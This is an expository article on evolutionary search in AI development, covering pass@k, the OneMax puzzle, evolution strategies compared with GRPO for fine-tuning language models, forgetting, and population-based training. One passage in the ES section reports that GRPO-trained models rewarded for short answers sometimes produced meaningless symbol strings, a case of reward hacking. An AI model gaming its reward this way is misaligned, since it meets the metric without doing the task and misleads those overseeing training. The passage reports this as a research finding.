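# Persistence of evolutionary search methods in modern AI development

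## Evolutionary search and the question it raises about design

Evolutionary search solves problems by repeated trial. A computer makes many variants of a thing (a program, the shape of a wing, the settings of a neural network), scores each one, keeps the better ones and makes new variants from those. The method is named for its likeness to biological evolution. The first experiments with it on computers date from the 1950s. AI developers still use it, and now often have a large language model write the variants. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to improve programs in this way.

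It is not obvious why evolutionary search should still be useful. An engineer who understands beams calculates how thick a beam must be instead of building a hundred bridges with beams of random thickness and keeping the ones that stand. AI systems now know a great deal about programming and AI research, so one might expect them to work in the same way, without trial and error. Whether they will depends on what the trials are for, which is easiest to see in small cases where one can count them.

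### How the search works

Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, reduce the many versions of the method to one loop. The search starts with a population of candidates, such as programs or sets of network weights. An evaluator, which is a test or a program, gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. Variation then makes new candidates by changing a copy of an old one (mutation) or combining parts of several (recombination, or crossover). The evaluator scores the new candidates, selection uses the scores to determine which candidates stay, and the loop repeats.

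Inheritance lets each round of the search build on the last instead of starting from nothing. A new candidate begins as a copy of an old one, so most of what made the parent good carries over, and the next change adds to it.

Systems built on language models still use almost all of this vocabulary. In the systems that *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes, the population is a database of programs, each stored with its scores, its code changes and the model's reasoning. The system draws one or more parents at random, favoring higher scores, and prompts the model to modify a parent or combine ideas from several. Many systems also split the population into "islands" that evolve separately, which keeps the programs from growing too alike. *EvoX* (2026) sorts the changes a system can request into fine-grained edits, coarse redesigns and free-form changes. The modern loop already combines blind search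 with understanding, because a language model's edits draw on what it has learned about code. This is a large difference from older methods, which changed programs at random without taking account of what the programs did.

Developers train nearly all neural networks by gradient descent, which computes the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, then makes all those changes together. It adjusts a single candidate instead of generating many and discarding the weaker ones. But it needs an error that varies smoothly with the weights, and many problems lack one. Writing programs is an example. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) explains that programs differ in length and structure, so there is no natural notion of a small step from one to the next, and that the evaluator has to run a program to score it. One wrong character can reduce a perfect score to zero. Evolutionary search needs only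 the score, and Bäck and colleagues count its modest requirements among its main strengths.

A third way is to design from understanding, where the designer deduces the solution from a model of the problem. Bäck and colleagues describe the traditional engineering version, in which someone writes a formal model that is close to the real problem but simple enough to solve with standard mathematics. They grant that this has been very successful. It fails when the model is simplified so much that its solution no longer solves the real problem.

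### Many tries without inheritance

The simplest use of trials is to make many independent attempts and keep one that works. This has variation and selection but no inheritance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a chance of about 63%, and 299 attempts give 95%. AI researchers call this quantity pass@k.

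Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the pass@k measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. If every problem had had the same 28.8% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the problems must have differed widely in difficulty. Three problems shown in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. At the lowest of these rates, a hundred attempts give only about a 39% chance of success. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that pass@k for a whole test is the average of each problem's chance of being solved within k attempts.

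Since p is unknown, it has to be estimated, but putting the estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. They used n = 200 for each problem.

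Two of their other findings bear on evolutionary search more generally. Variety helps more when there are many attempts. For one mid-sized model, the best setting of "temperature", which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Results also depend heavily on the evaluator. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program in a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems, but when the researchers chose one program by the model's confidence, without running the tests, it was correct for only 44.5%. For a third of the problems, the model had produced a correct program that this method failed to select.

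*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula holds only for independent draws. Evolutionary search deliberately makes the draws dependent by starting each new candidate from an earlier one, which can produce very large gains.

### A hidden string of 20 bits

In the puzzle theorists call OneMax, a solver tries to guess a secret string of, say, 20 zeros and ones, and an evaluator reports how many bits of each guess are correct. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys what is known about OneMax, which theorists have studied more than any other puzzle of its kind.

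There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible strings. A searcher who ignores the scores and guesses at random needs about a million tries on average, or about half a million if she never repeats a guess. Faster search is possible only because the evaluator gives partial credit. Doerr notes that if it reported only "right" or "wrong", no method could beat the half-million average.

Now let the searcher use the scores in the crudest evolutionary way. She holds one string, flips one bit at random, and keeps the new string unless its score is lower. Say she starts with ten bits right and ten wrong. Half of all flips hit a wrong bit, so the first improvement takes two flips on average. With nine bits wrong the next takes 20/9 flips, and so on down to the last wrong bit, which takes 20. The total is

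20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 58.6.

So the search needs about 59 trials instead of a million. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, prove the general version and show that starting from a random string, rather than one that is exactly half right, saves about half a flip. The search keeps each success while looking for the next, which biologists and computer scientists call cumulative selection.

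Most of the 59 trials are still wasted. The last three bits alone take nearly 37, because the searcher keeps flipping bits that are already right. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) traces this to the coupon-collector effect, in which someone who picks at random from a set takes a long time to pick every member at least once. A searcher who goes through the string in order, flipping each bit once and keeping the better value, needs at most 20 flips after scoring her first string. She uses the same evaluator as before, and adds only a record of which bits she has tested and the knowledge that each bit counts separately.

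Better reasoning can reduce the number of scores needed even further. Each score is one of 21 numbers and carries at most about 4.4 bits of information, so even a perfect reasoner needs at least five scores to be sure of identifying 20 bits. According to Doerr, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that, for long strings, a searcher can come within a constant factor of this limit by scoring a batch of random strings, selecting none of them, and then deducing the target from the scores. More informative scores also help. If the evaluator gave the bits weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one score would reveal exactly which bits were right, and the second guess would be correct. Gradient descent owes much of its efficiency to similar feedback, since it gets a direction for every model weight at once.

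Finally, a searcher who can read the evaluator's code finds the secret string written there and needs no trials, except perhaps one to confirm it. Doerr calls the situation black-box when the searcher learns only from scores, and white-box when the searcher can inspect the problem itself. The number of trials fell from a million to none because the searcher knew or could work out more.

Herbert Simon made the same point with the example of a safe in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. Simon wrote that previous experience can also make search selective, because someone who has solved a similar problem can try the old path first and may need little or no trial and error.

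Using knowledge to replace trials can require more reasoning, though this isn't apparent in the string puzzle because the reasoning there is so easy. Doerr gives the harder case of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. A searcher can learn the whole network by asking about every pair of points, which takes n(n − 1)/2 questions for n points, and then needs no further trials. But working out the answer from that knowledge may take an enormous amount of computing. A designer may therefore know everything relevant and still find it easier to test candidates than to deduce the answer.

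The puzzle is also unusually well suited to step-by-step improvement. Suppose the evaluator gave a score of zero to every string with exactly 19 bits right. A searcher with 18 right would then lower her score by correcting either of the two wrong bits alone. She would have to flip both together, and there are 190 pairs to choose from. Doerr surveys a family of such "jump" problems, in which the search time rises steeply with the width of the gap. Real problems have gaps like this too, including one from the beginning of the field.

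### Origins

In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, set out to find low-drag shapes by experiment. To check the method, they put a foldable plate in a wind tunnel, knowing that the best shape was flat. Adjusting one variable at a time, which works so well on the 20-bit string, left them stuck with an S-shaped fold. Rechenberg then suggested making small random changes and keeping only those that reduced the drag, and this flattened the plate. The work led to evolution strategies, which vary lists of numbers. At about the same time, Lawrence Fogel in the United States began evolving finite-state machines, simple automata that read one symbol after another, to predict the next symbol. John Holland at the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms, which work on strings of bits and, as Altenberg (2016) notes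 in *Evolutionary Computation*, emphasize recombination. In the early 1990s John Koza and others began evolving whole programs, represented as trees that could swap branches. Alan Turing had described a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion before any of them, in a 1948 passage included in Langdon's genetic programming bibliography. The schools had surprisingly little contact, and Bäck and colleagues date their first real meetings to the early 1990s.

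### Need or convenience

None of the pioneers had a model that could read a program and identify what was wrong with it. Today's developers do, yet they still use variation and selection. Any designer, however capable, may need these methods because hard problems always contain something that nobody can work out beforehand. That claim has a philosophical side as well as an empirical one. Alternatively, the methods may just be convenient, because present models are imperfect designers and there is little reason to spend a week understanding one program when a computer can test ten thousand overnight.

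Simon would have treated this as a matter of degree. He held that all human problem solving, from the clumsiest to the most insightful, combines trial and error with selectivity. If he was right, a better designer relies more on selectivity and less on trial and error, but how far that shift can go is an open question. Three kinds of evidence bear on it.

The easiest evidence to collect is whether leading developers use evolutionary search now. If they had dropped it, the case that it is needed would be weak. Their continued use shows that it is useful somewhere, but both readings predict this, and habit or cheap computing could fully explain it.

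The evidence for evolutionary search is stronger if it beats the alternatives when every method has the same budget of money, computation or evaluations. Without a matched budget the comparison means little, because pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with k even when no candidate builds on an earlier one. An evolutionary search that has tried ten thousand programs should beat a single attempt by the same model. It is fairer to compare it with ten thousand independent attempts, or with a model that plans its own experiments on the same budget. Even a clear win shows only that the search beat the particular designer it was tested against.

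The most relevant evidence is whether a better designer needs less search on the same problem. When a designer's chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 10%, the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success falls from 299 to 29, and at 50% it is five. But people who get a better designer usually give it harder problems, on which its chance of success may be back at 1%. The total number of trials can then stay level or grow, even as the number needed for any given problem falls. Comparing weaker and stronger designers on the same task, with the same evaluator, can therefore show whether better designers need less search, while counting how much evolutionary search developers run cannot.

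## Evolution strategies for training network weights

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models with billions of weights by changing the weights at random and testing the results. Their method, evolution strategies (ES), descends from the one used to flatten the plate in the Berlin wind tunnel. Evolutionary search faces its strongest competitor in weight training, where gradient descent needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network for each update and so seems to leave little reason to try random changes.

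### One update

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple version. Training starts with a single network, whose weights form a long list of numbers, θ. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, each as long as θ, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each list, run the network with the weights θ + σεᵢ on a batch of problems and record its score, Rᵢ. The small number σ sets the size of the changes.
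3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives zᵢ.
4. Add the score-weighted average of the perturbations to the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

The update moves the weights toward perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below average. ES then discards all N perturbed networks and starts the next round from the new θ.

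The mathematics behind this deals with scores that jump. A model's answer is right or wrong, and a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it as it was, so the score F(θ) often has no useful slope. ES climbs a smoothed objective instead, the average score of the networks around θ:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

where E stands for the average over random ε. This changes smoothly even where F jumps, because a small shift in θ changes the share of nearby networks that get the answer right. Its gradient is E[F(θ + σε) ε]/σ, and the estimate from N samples is

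ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

The four steps above use the same formula, with standardised scores and with 1/σ absorbed into the learning rate.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its score is F(w) = −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. At w = 0 the true gradient is −2(w − 3) = 6. With σ = 1 and the perturbations +1 and −1, the scores are F(1) = −4 and F(−1) = −16. The two-sided estimate is half their difference, (−4 + 16)/2 = 6, which equals the true gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the two-sided difference gives the exact slope along a perturbation of any size for every quadratic function. For other functions it is an approximation. For example, the slope of w³ at w = 0 is 0, but the same two perturbations give an estimate of 1.

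The example also shows why the scores need standardising. The perturbation +1 contributes −4 × 1 = −4, which points the wrong way, and −1 contributes −16 × −1 = 16. Only their average, 6, is correct. Subtracting the mean score of −10 turns the scores into +6 and −6, so each perturbation contributes 6. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 6, turns the scores into +1 and −1. The update keeps its direction, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

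### Why it seemed unable to scale

Two trials are enough to find which way to change a single weight. In a network with d weights, a random perturbation is almost at right angles to the direction that would help, so each score gives very little information about that direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate the expected squared error of the gradient estimate for a locally linear function. With N ordinary two-sided perturbations, the error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, or about 33 million times for a billion weights and 30 perturbations.

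Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI already discussed this objection in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where they trained small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They granted that ES resembles measuring the slope in random directions, and that theory predicts a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. But they argued that the difficulty depends on how many directions matter to the problem. For example, duplicating every input of a linear model doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder.

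Their results revived interest in ES. Each processor could regenerate the others' perturbations from shared random seeds, so the processors only had to exchange scores. ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. On 51 Atari games, ES did better than the gradient-based method A3C on 23 and worse on 28, using about the same computation but at least three times as much data. Even so, the largest networks trained directly with ES before 2025 had only a few million weights by Qiu and colleagues' count, while language models have thousands of times as many.

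### The gradient-based rival

By then, developers were fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Researchers usually compare ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that became standard after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1.

For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers and a checker gives each one a reward, rᵢ. GRPO standardises the rewards within the group to get an "advantage" for each answer:

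Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the group gives no signal. Backpropagation then changes the weights so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers becomes more likely, and every token in the wrong ones less likely. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO maximises the average, over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, of

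min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ within a small distance c of 1. Once a good token's probability has risen by the factor 1 + c, raising it further gains nothing, which limits each update.

GRPO and ES therefore both learn from standardised scores of random trials. GRPO samples different answers from one network and uses backpropagation to find which weights to change, while ES tries different networks and only needs to run them. ES uses less memory because it doesn't have to store the intermediate results and gradients that backpropagation requires.

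### The return for language models

Qiu and colleagues used ES with a population of only 30 to tune all the weights of seven language models, which had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights each. They stored random seeds in place of the perturbations and changed the weights one layer at a time, so training took little more memory than running the model. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. With the same number of training evaluations for every method, ES raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average and GRPO by 21. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model went from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES, and to 32.5% with the better of two GRPO versions.

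Much of this lead probably came from weak GRPO runs. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code with a separate implementation of GRPO. On Countdown with the small model Llama-3.2-1B, ES scored 15.2%, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had found. But GRPO scored 37.6%, compared with at most 14.5% in Qiu and colleagues' runs. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four points.

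Even a draw is surprising given the factor of 33 million. The likely explanation is that most of the error lies in directions that hardly affect what the model does. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that ES performs a random walk in such directions, and that the squared distance it covers after T updates is about α²dT/N. For a model with 4 billion weights trained for 100 updates with N = 30 and α = 0.00075, the formula predicts a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0. Nearly all the movement under ES was noise, yet the two versions scored about the same on Countdown, with 75.1% for ES and 74.5% for GRPO.

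Bigger models may even be easier to train this way. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 perturbations on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model with half a billion weights needed 32 perturbations to come close to the reward it got with 64, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights needed only 16. The researchers suggest that a larger pretrained model has more ways to improve close to its starting weights.

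Speed was a separate obstacle. A graphics processor is fast when it loads a set of weights once and applies them to many inputs, but in ordinary ES every member of the population has its own weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, they draw two thin random matrices, A (m × r) and B (n × r), and use E = ABᵀ/√r as the perturbation. With r = 1 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input x, the network computes

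(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx),

so the whole population shares the expensive multiplications by W and each member adds a cheap correction. Training billion-weight models with large populations became about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Each perturbation is very restricted, but a weighted average of many of them is not. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that at a width of 4,096 the restriction adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance.

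EGGROLL made it possible to test ES on models trained from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that used only integers for its weights and calculations, a design poorly suited to gradient descent. With a population of 1,048,576, its error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with the same amount of data per step. But ES used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did far worse than the large ones, which fits the idea that 30 perturbations suffice in fine-tuning because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

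When used to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-weight model, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23% with the same hardware and time. The model was an RWKV, a recurrent design that leaves memory free for more parallel trials, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. On Qwen models, which are transformers like most current language models, the two methods performed similarly.

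The method is still improving quickly. Kaya and Hashemi replaced EGGROLL's paired perturbations with single ones, comparing each score with the average of the others. With the same training time, a 14-billion-weight model reached 79.1% on GSM8K with this change and 71.2% without it. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust how much each problem counts according to how many perturbed networks solve it. They report that their method needs less running time and memory than GRPO, even when GRPO trains only a small set of added weights.

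### Forgetting

A model whose weights move far from their starting values may lose abilities that its new training doesn't test. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, the ES model had moved about a thousand times as far from the original as the GRPO model, and GRPO had left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged. Abdi and colleagues concluded that large and widespread weight changes cause the forgetting.

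Hoy and colleagues found a milder version of this in April 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 200 examples for each. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, its score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. When they trained the model on each task separately for 300 updates, ES beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But when they trained it on the tasks in turn, 300 ES updates per task clearly damaged its performance on earlier tasks. With 100 updates per task, ES preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO did.

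Ba and colleagues doubt that the loss of ability is caused by how far the weights move. The weights of their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of their GRPO models, yet most of the small weight changes could be undone with little loss on the trained task. They also tested three models on five tasks outside the training data. The average chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries rose under ES for all three models and fell under GRPO. They think Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set, and tested too few models and tasks to show a general loss of ability.

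This reply is plausible but incomplete. A model trained with GRPO on the same 200 problems did not forget, so the small training set cannot be the full explanation. At the least, ES must be more prone than GRPO to overfitting on such a set. Allowing 32 tries is also a lenient test. On single tries, the 7-billion-weight model that Ba and colleagues trained with ES did slightly worse than the original on four of the five outside tasks, by about one point at most. An experiment that varied only the size of the training set could settle whether the small set causes the forgetting.

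### One try or many

Ba and colleagues also ran the most careful comparison of what ES and GRPO are good for. They matched the computation, using 32 perturbations for ES and eight answers per problem for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, including science questions and programming. They trained a fourth model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, on harder maths problems and gave it four maths tests. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved, in the order original model / GRPO / ES.

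| Model | One try (pass@1) | 16 tries (pass@16) | 32 tries (pass@32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 75.4 / 75.1 / 76.0 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 74.0 / 72.7 / 75.8 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 80.3 / 79.0 / 80.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 73.5 / 74.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

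For every model, GRPO scored higher on single tries and ES scored higher on 16 and 32 tries, though the differences were small, at most 3.4 points. After the GSM8K training, GRPO left models worse than the originals on both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few that already work, an effect called entropy collapse.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES usually matched reinforcement learning when models had two tries at each problem and beat it when they had more. After ES training, a 7-billion-weight maths model could no longer solve 24 problems across three maths tests that it could solve before, but it could solve 84 new ones. After reinforcement learning, it lost 106 and gained 52. For these larger tests, they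 compared their own ES models with reinforcement-learning models that other groups had published, so the evidence from Ba and colleagues is cleaner.

The population may be part of the reason. Suppose one network solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. One answer from each gives a 91% chance of at least one success, while two answers from a network that succeeds half the time give a 75% chance. Ba and colleagues prove that a varied population never does worse than a uniform one with the same average. But ES ends with a single network, and they can show that it keeps the advantage only under certain conditions.

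The two methods can also work in sequence. Trained with ES for the first half of its updates and GRPO for the second, the DeepSeek model scored 52.3% on one try, close to GRPO alone, and 79.2% on 32 tries, better than either method alone. But the Llama model, trained in the same order, scored 76.5% on 32 tries, below GRPO alone.

### Evolution or a gradient estimate

Salimans and colleagues describe ES both as a search "inspired by natural evolution" and as a way of estimating a gradient. ES has a population, random variation and fitness scores, but it doesn't select candidates in the usual sense. Even the worst candidate contributes to the update, by pushing the weights away from itself, and only the central network, θ, persists from one round to the next.

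A proof by Sarkar and colleagues also supports the gradient reading. Under certain smoothness conditions, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided that the perturbations shrink fast enough. Kaya and Hashemi checked this on small blocks of weights in a real language model. Averaged over 8,192 perturbations, the ES update had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means identical directions.

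With larger perturbations, ES differs from gradient descent because it searches for a region where many neighbouring networks score well, and can pass over a narrow peak that gradient descent would climb. Qiu and colleagues think this is why ES was less prone to reward hacking when they rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised them for straying from the original model, while models trained with ES did not.

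The success of ES therefore supports the claim that capable designers need variation and selection less strongly than its name suggests. In fine-tuning, its random trials mostly recover information that backpropagation can compute directly, and its benefits to developers are lower memory use, easy parallel running and perhaps a wider range of answers. The evidence that they need it is stronger where no usable gradient exists, as in the whole-number language model, but ES required an extremely large amount of computation there.

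No leading developer has announced that it trains its flagship models with ES. Qiu and colleagues call reinforcement learning the predominant choice for fine-tuning, and the largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion weights. Developers disclose little about their training, so some may use ES privately. The most active public advocate of ES is the IT company Cognizant, whose AI laboratory led the work of both Qiu and Hayes. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (March 2026) called ES competitive with reinforcement learning on maths, a more modest claim than Cognizant had made for Countdown. On a later poster about the same work, Qiu, Gan and colleagues say their next steps include overcoming forgetting and combining the two methods, so that ES explores and reinforcement learning refines what ES finds.

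## Population-based training and the merging of models

Gradient descent computes how to change a network's weights, but someone must still choose the training settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. A poor choice may only become apparent after days of training, and ordinary backpropagation doesn't compute gradients for hyperparameters. Population-based training (PBT) uses gradient descent to train the weights of many networks at once, and uses variation and selection to adjust their hyperparameters.

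### One round with four runs

Developers used to tune settings in two main ways. Some trained networks one after another and used each result to choose the next settings, which is slow. Others trained many networks in parallel with random settings and kept the best, which uses most of the computation on poor settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combined the two methods. In one version, each run in the bottom 20% of the population periodically receives the weights and settings of a run from the top 20%. The system then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training.

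Suppose there are only four runs, so that the worst simply copies the best. After 10,000 steps they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Learning rate | Score | What PBT does | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 62 | Leaves it alone | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.0040 | 71 | Leaves it alone | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.0002 | 48 | Copies B, then multiplies the rate by 0.8 | 0.0032 |
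| D | 0.0100 | 55 | Leaves it alone | 0.0100 |

After another 10,000 steps, C has the highest score, 79, and D the lowest, 57. D receives C's weights and 0.8 times C's learning rate, or 0.00256. The weights now in D have trained at 0.0040 and then 0.0032, and will continue at 0.00256, so they follow a learning-rate schedule that nobody set in advance.

A schedule can beat any fixed setting because the best setting changes during training. For example, large steps make fast progress at first but overshoot later. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models, PBT found a learning-rate schedule that started small, jumped a thousandfold and then gradually declined, much like the one experts had tuned by hand. In another experiment, training with the settings fixed at PBT's final values gave worse results than full PBT.

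They also compared PBT with random search using the same number of runs. With 40 runs, PBT raised the best agents' average score on a set of 3D tasks from 93% to 106% of human performance. It raised the score from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, but only from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. In translation, where the baseline was a set of heavily tuned settings, PBT raised the test score from 22.30 to 22.65 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

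Part of the gain from PBT comes from copying weights, whatever the settings. In reinforcement learning, one agent may find a reward by luck, and copying its weights lets the whole population benefit. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that populations can improve results significantly even without tuning settings. It also explains that PBT suits reinforcement learning so well because the data shift as the agent learns, so the best settings shift too.

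### Games, speech and self-driving cars

DeepMind used PBT on a larger scale to train 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which players raid each other's bases (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a five-minute game contains thousands of actions and only one result. Each agent therefore had its own set of rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. PBT varied these rewards and other settings, and selected agents by their estimated chance of beating one another.

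The agents' rewards changed over training, as learning rates do. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. In a tournament with 40 human players, teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map, but on changing maps they won only 25% of games after 12 hours of practice.

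AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a less clear case. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) lists it among PBT's successes, but this describes the first version better than the final one. In the first version, described in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), new agents branched off from existing ones, and the settings that defined each agent's learning objective could change during training. Both features are close to PBT proper. After 14 days of training, this version beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0.

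*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the later version of AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of human players. They trained 12 agents for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies as opponents, which produced a league of almost 900 players. The system used scores mainly to choose each agent's opponents, and the three main agents played more often against those that were hardest for them to beat. The other nine agents were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. After an exploiter had joined the league, the system could reset it to a network trained on human games, whereas PBT would have given it a better agent's weights. The final AlphaStar therefore relied more on reinforcement learning against an archive of varied opponents than on PBT.

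Waymo, the self-driving car company, used PBT on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. DeepMind (2019), which worked with Waymo, says the aim was to reduce false alarms while still finding more than 99% of these road users. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that PBT gave 24% fewer false alarms with half the training time and computation, and that Waymo then built it into its own systems. Waymo (2020) later used a successor to PBT to search for useful ways of distorting lidar data, so that its networks could learn from more varied examples. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) at Google and DeepMind turned PBT into a general service, described in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, and used it to train a WaveNet model for synthesising speech.

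### Early leaders and lost variety

PBT is greedy because it selects runs by their current scores, not by how much they could still improve. In the invented example, run C might have overtaken the others by the end, but PBT erased its weights after 10,000 steps. Repeated copying also fills the population with descendants of a few runs, leaving less variety to select from. Jaderberg and colleagues saw both problems in their 2017 experiments, where populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

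Larger populations require more computation, so researchers have looked for other remedies. VentureBeat reports that Waymo divided the population into niches, let runs compete only within their own niche, and gave unusual networks an advantage. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* compares different parts of the population at different intervals, which gives more time to runs that start slowly. It also describes two methods that save computation. PB2 uses a statistical model to choose promising settings instead of changing them at random, so small populations suffice, and SEARL lets all the agents learn from one shared store of experience.

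A developer can also train the population once and reuse the schedule it finds. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) tested this by training single networks on schedules that populations had discovered. The results were similar to PBT's in image classification but worse in reinforcement learning, where training is less stable. In unstable settings, then, part of PBT's benefit comes from how it trains the weights, not from the schedule alone.

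### Large language models

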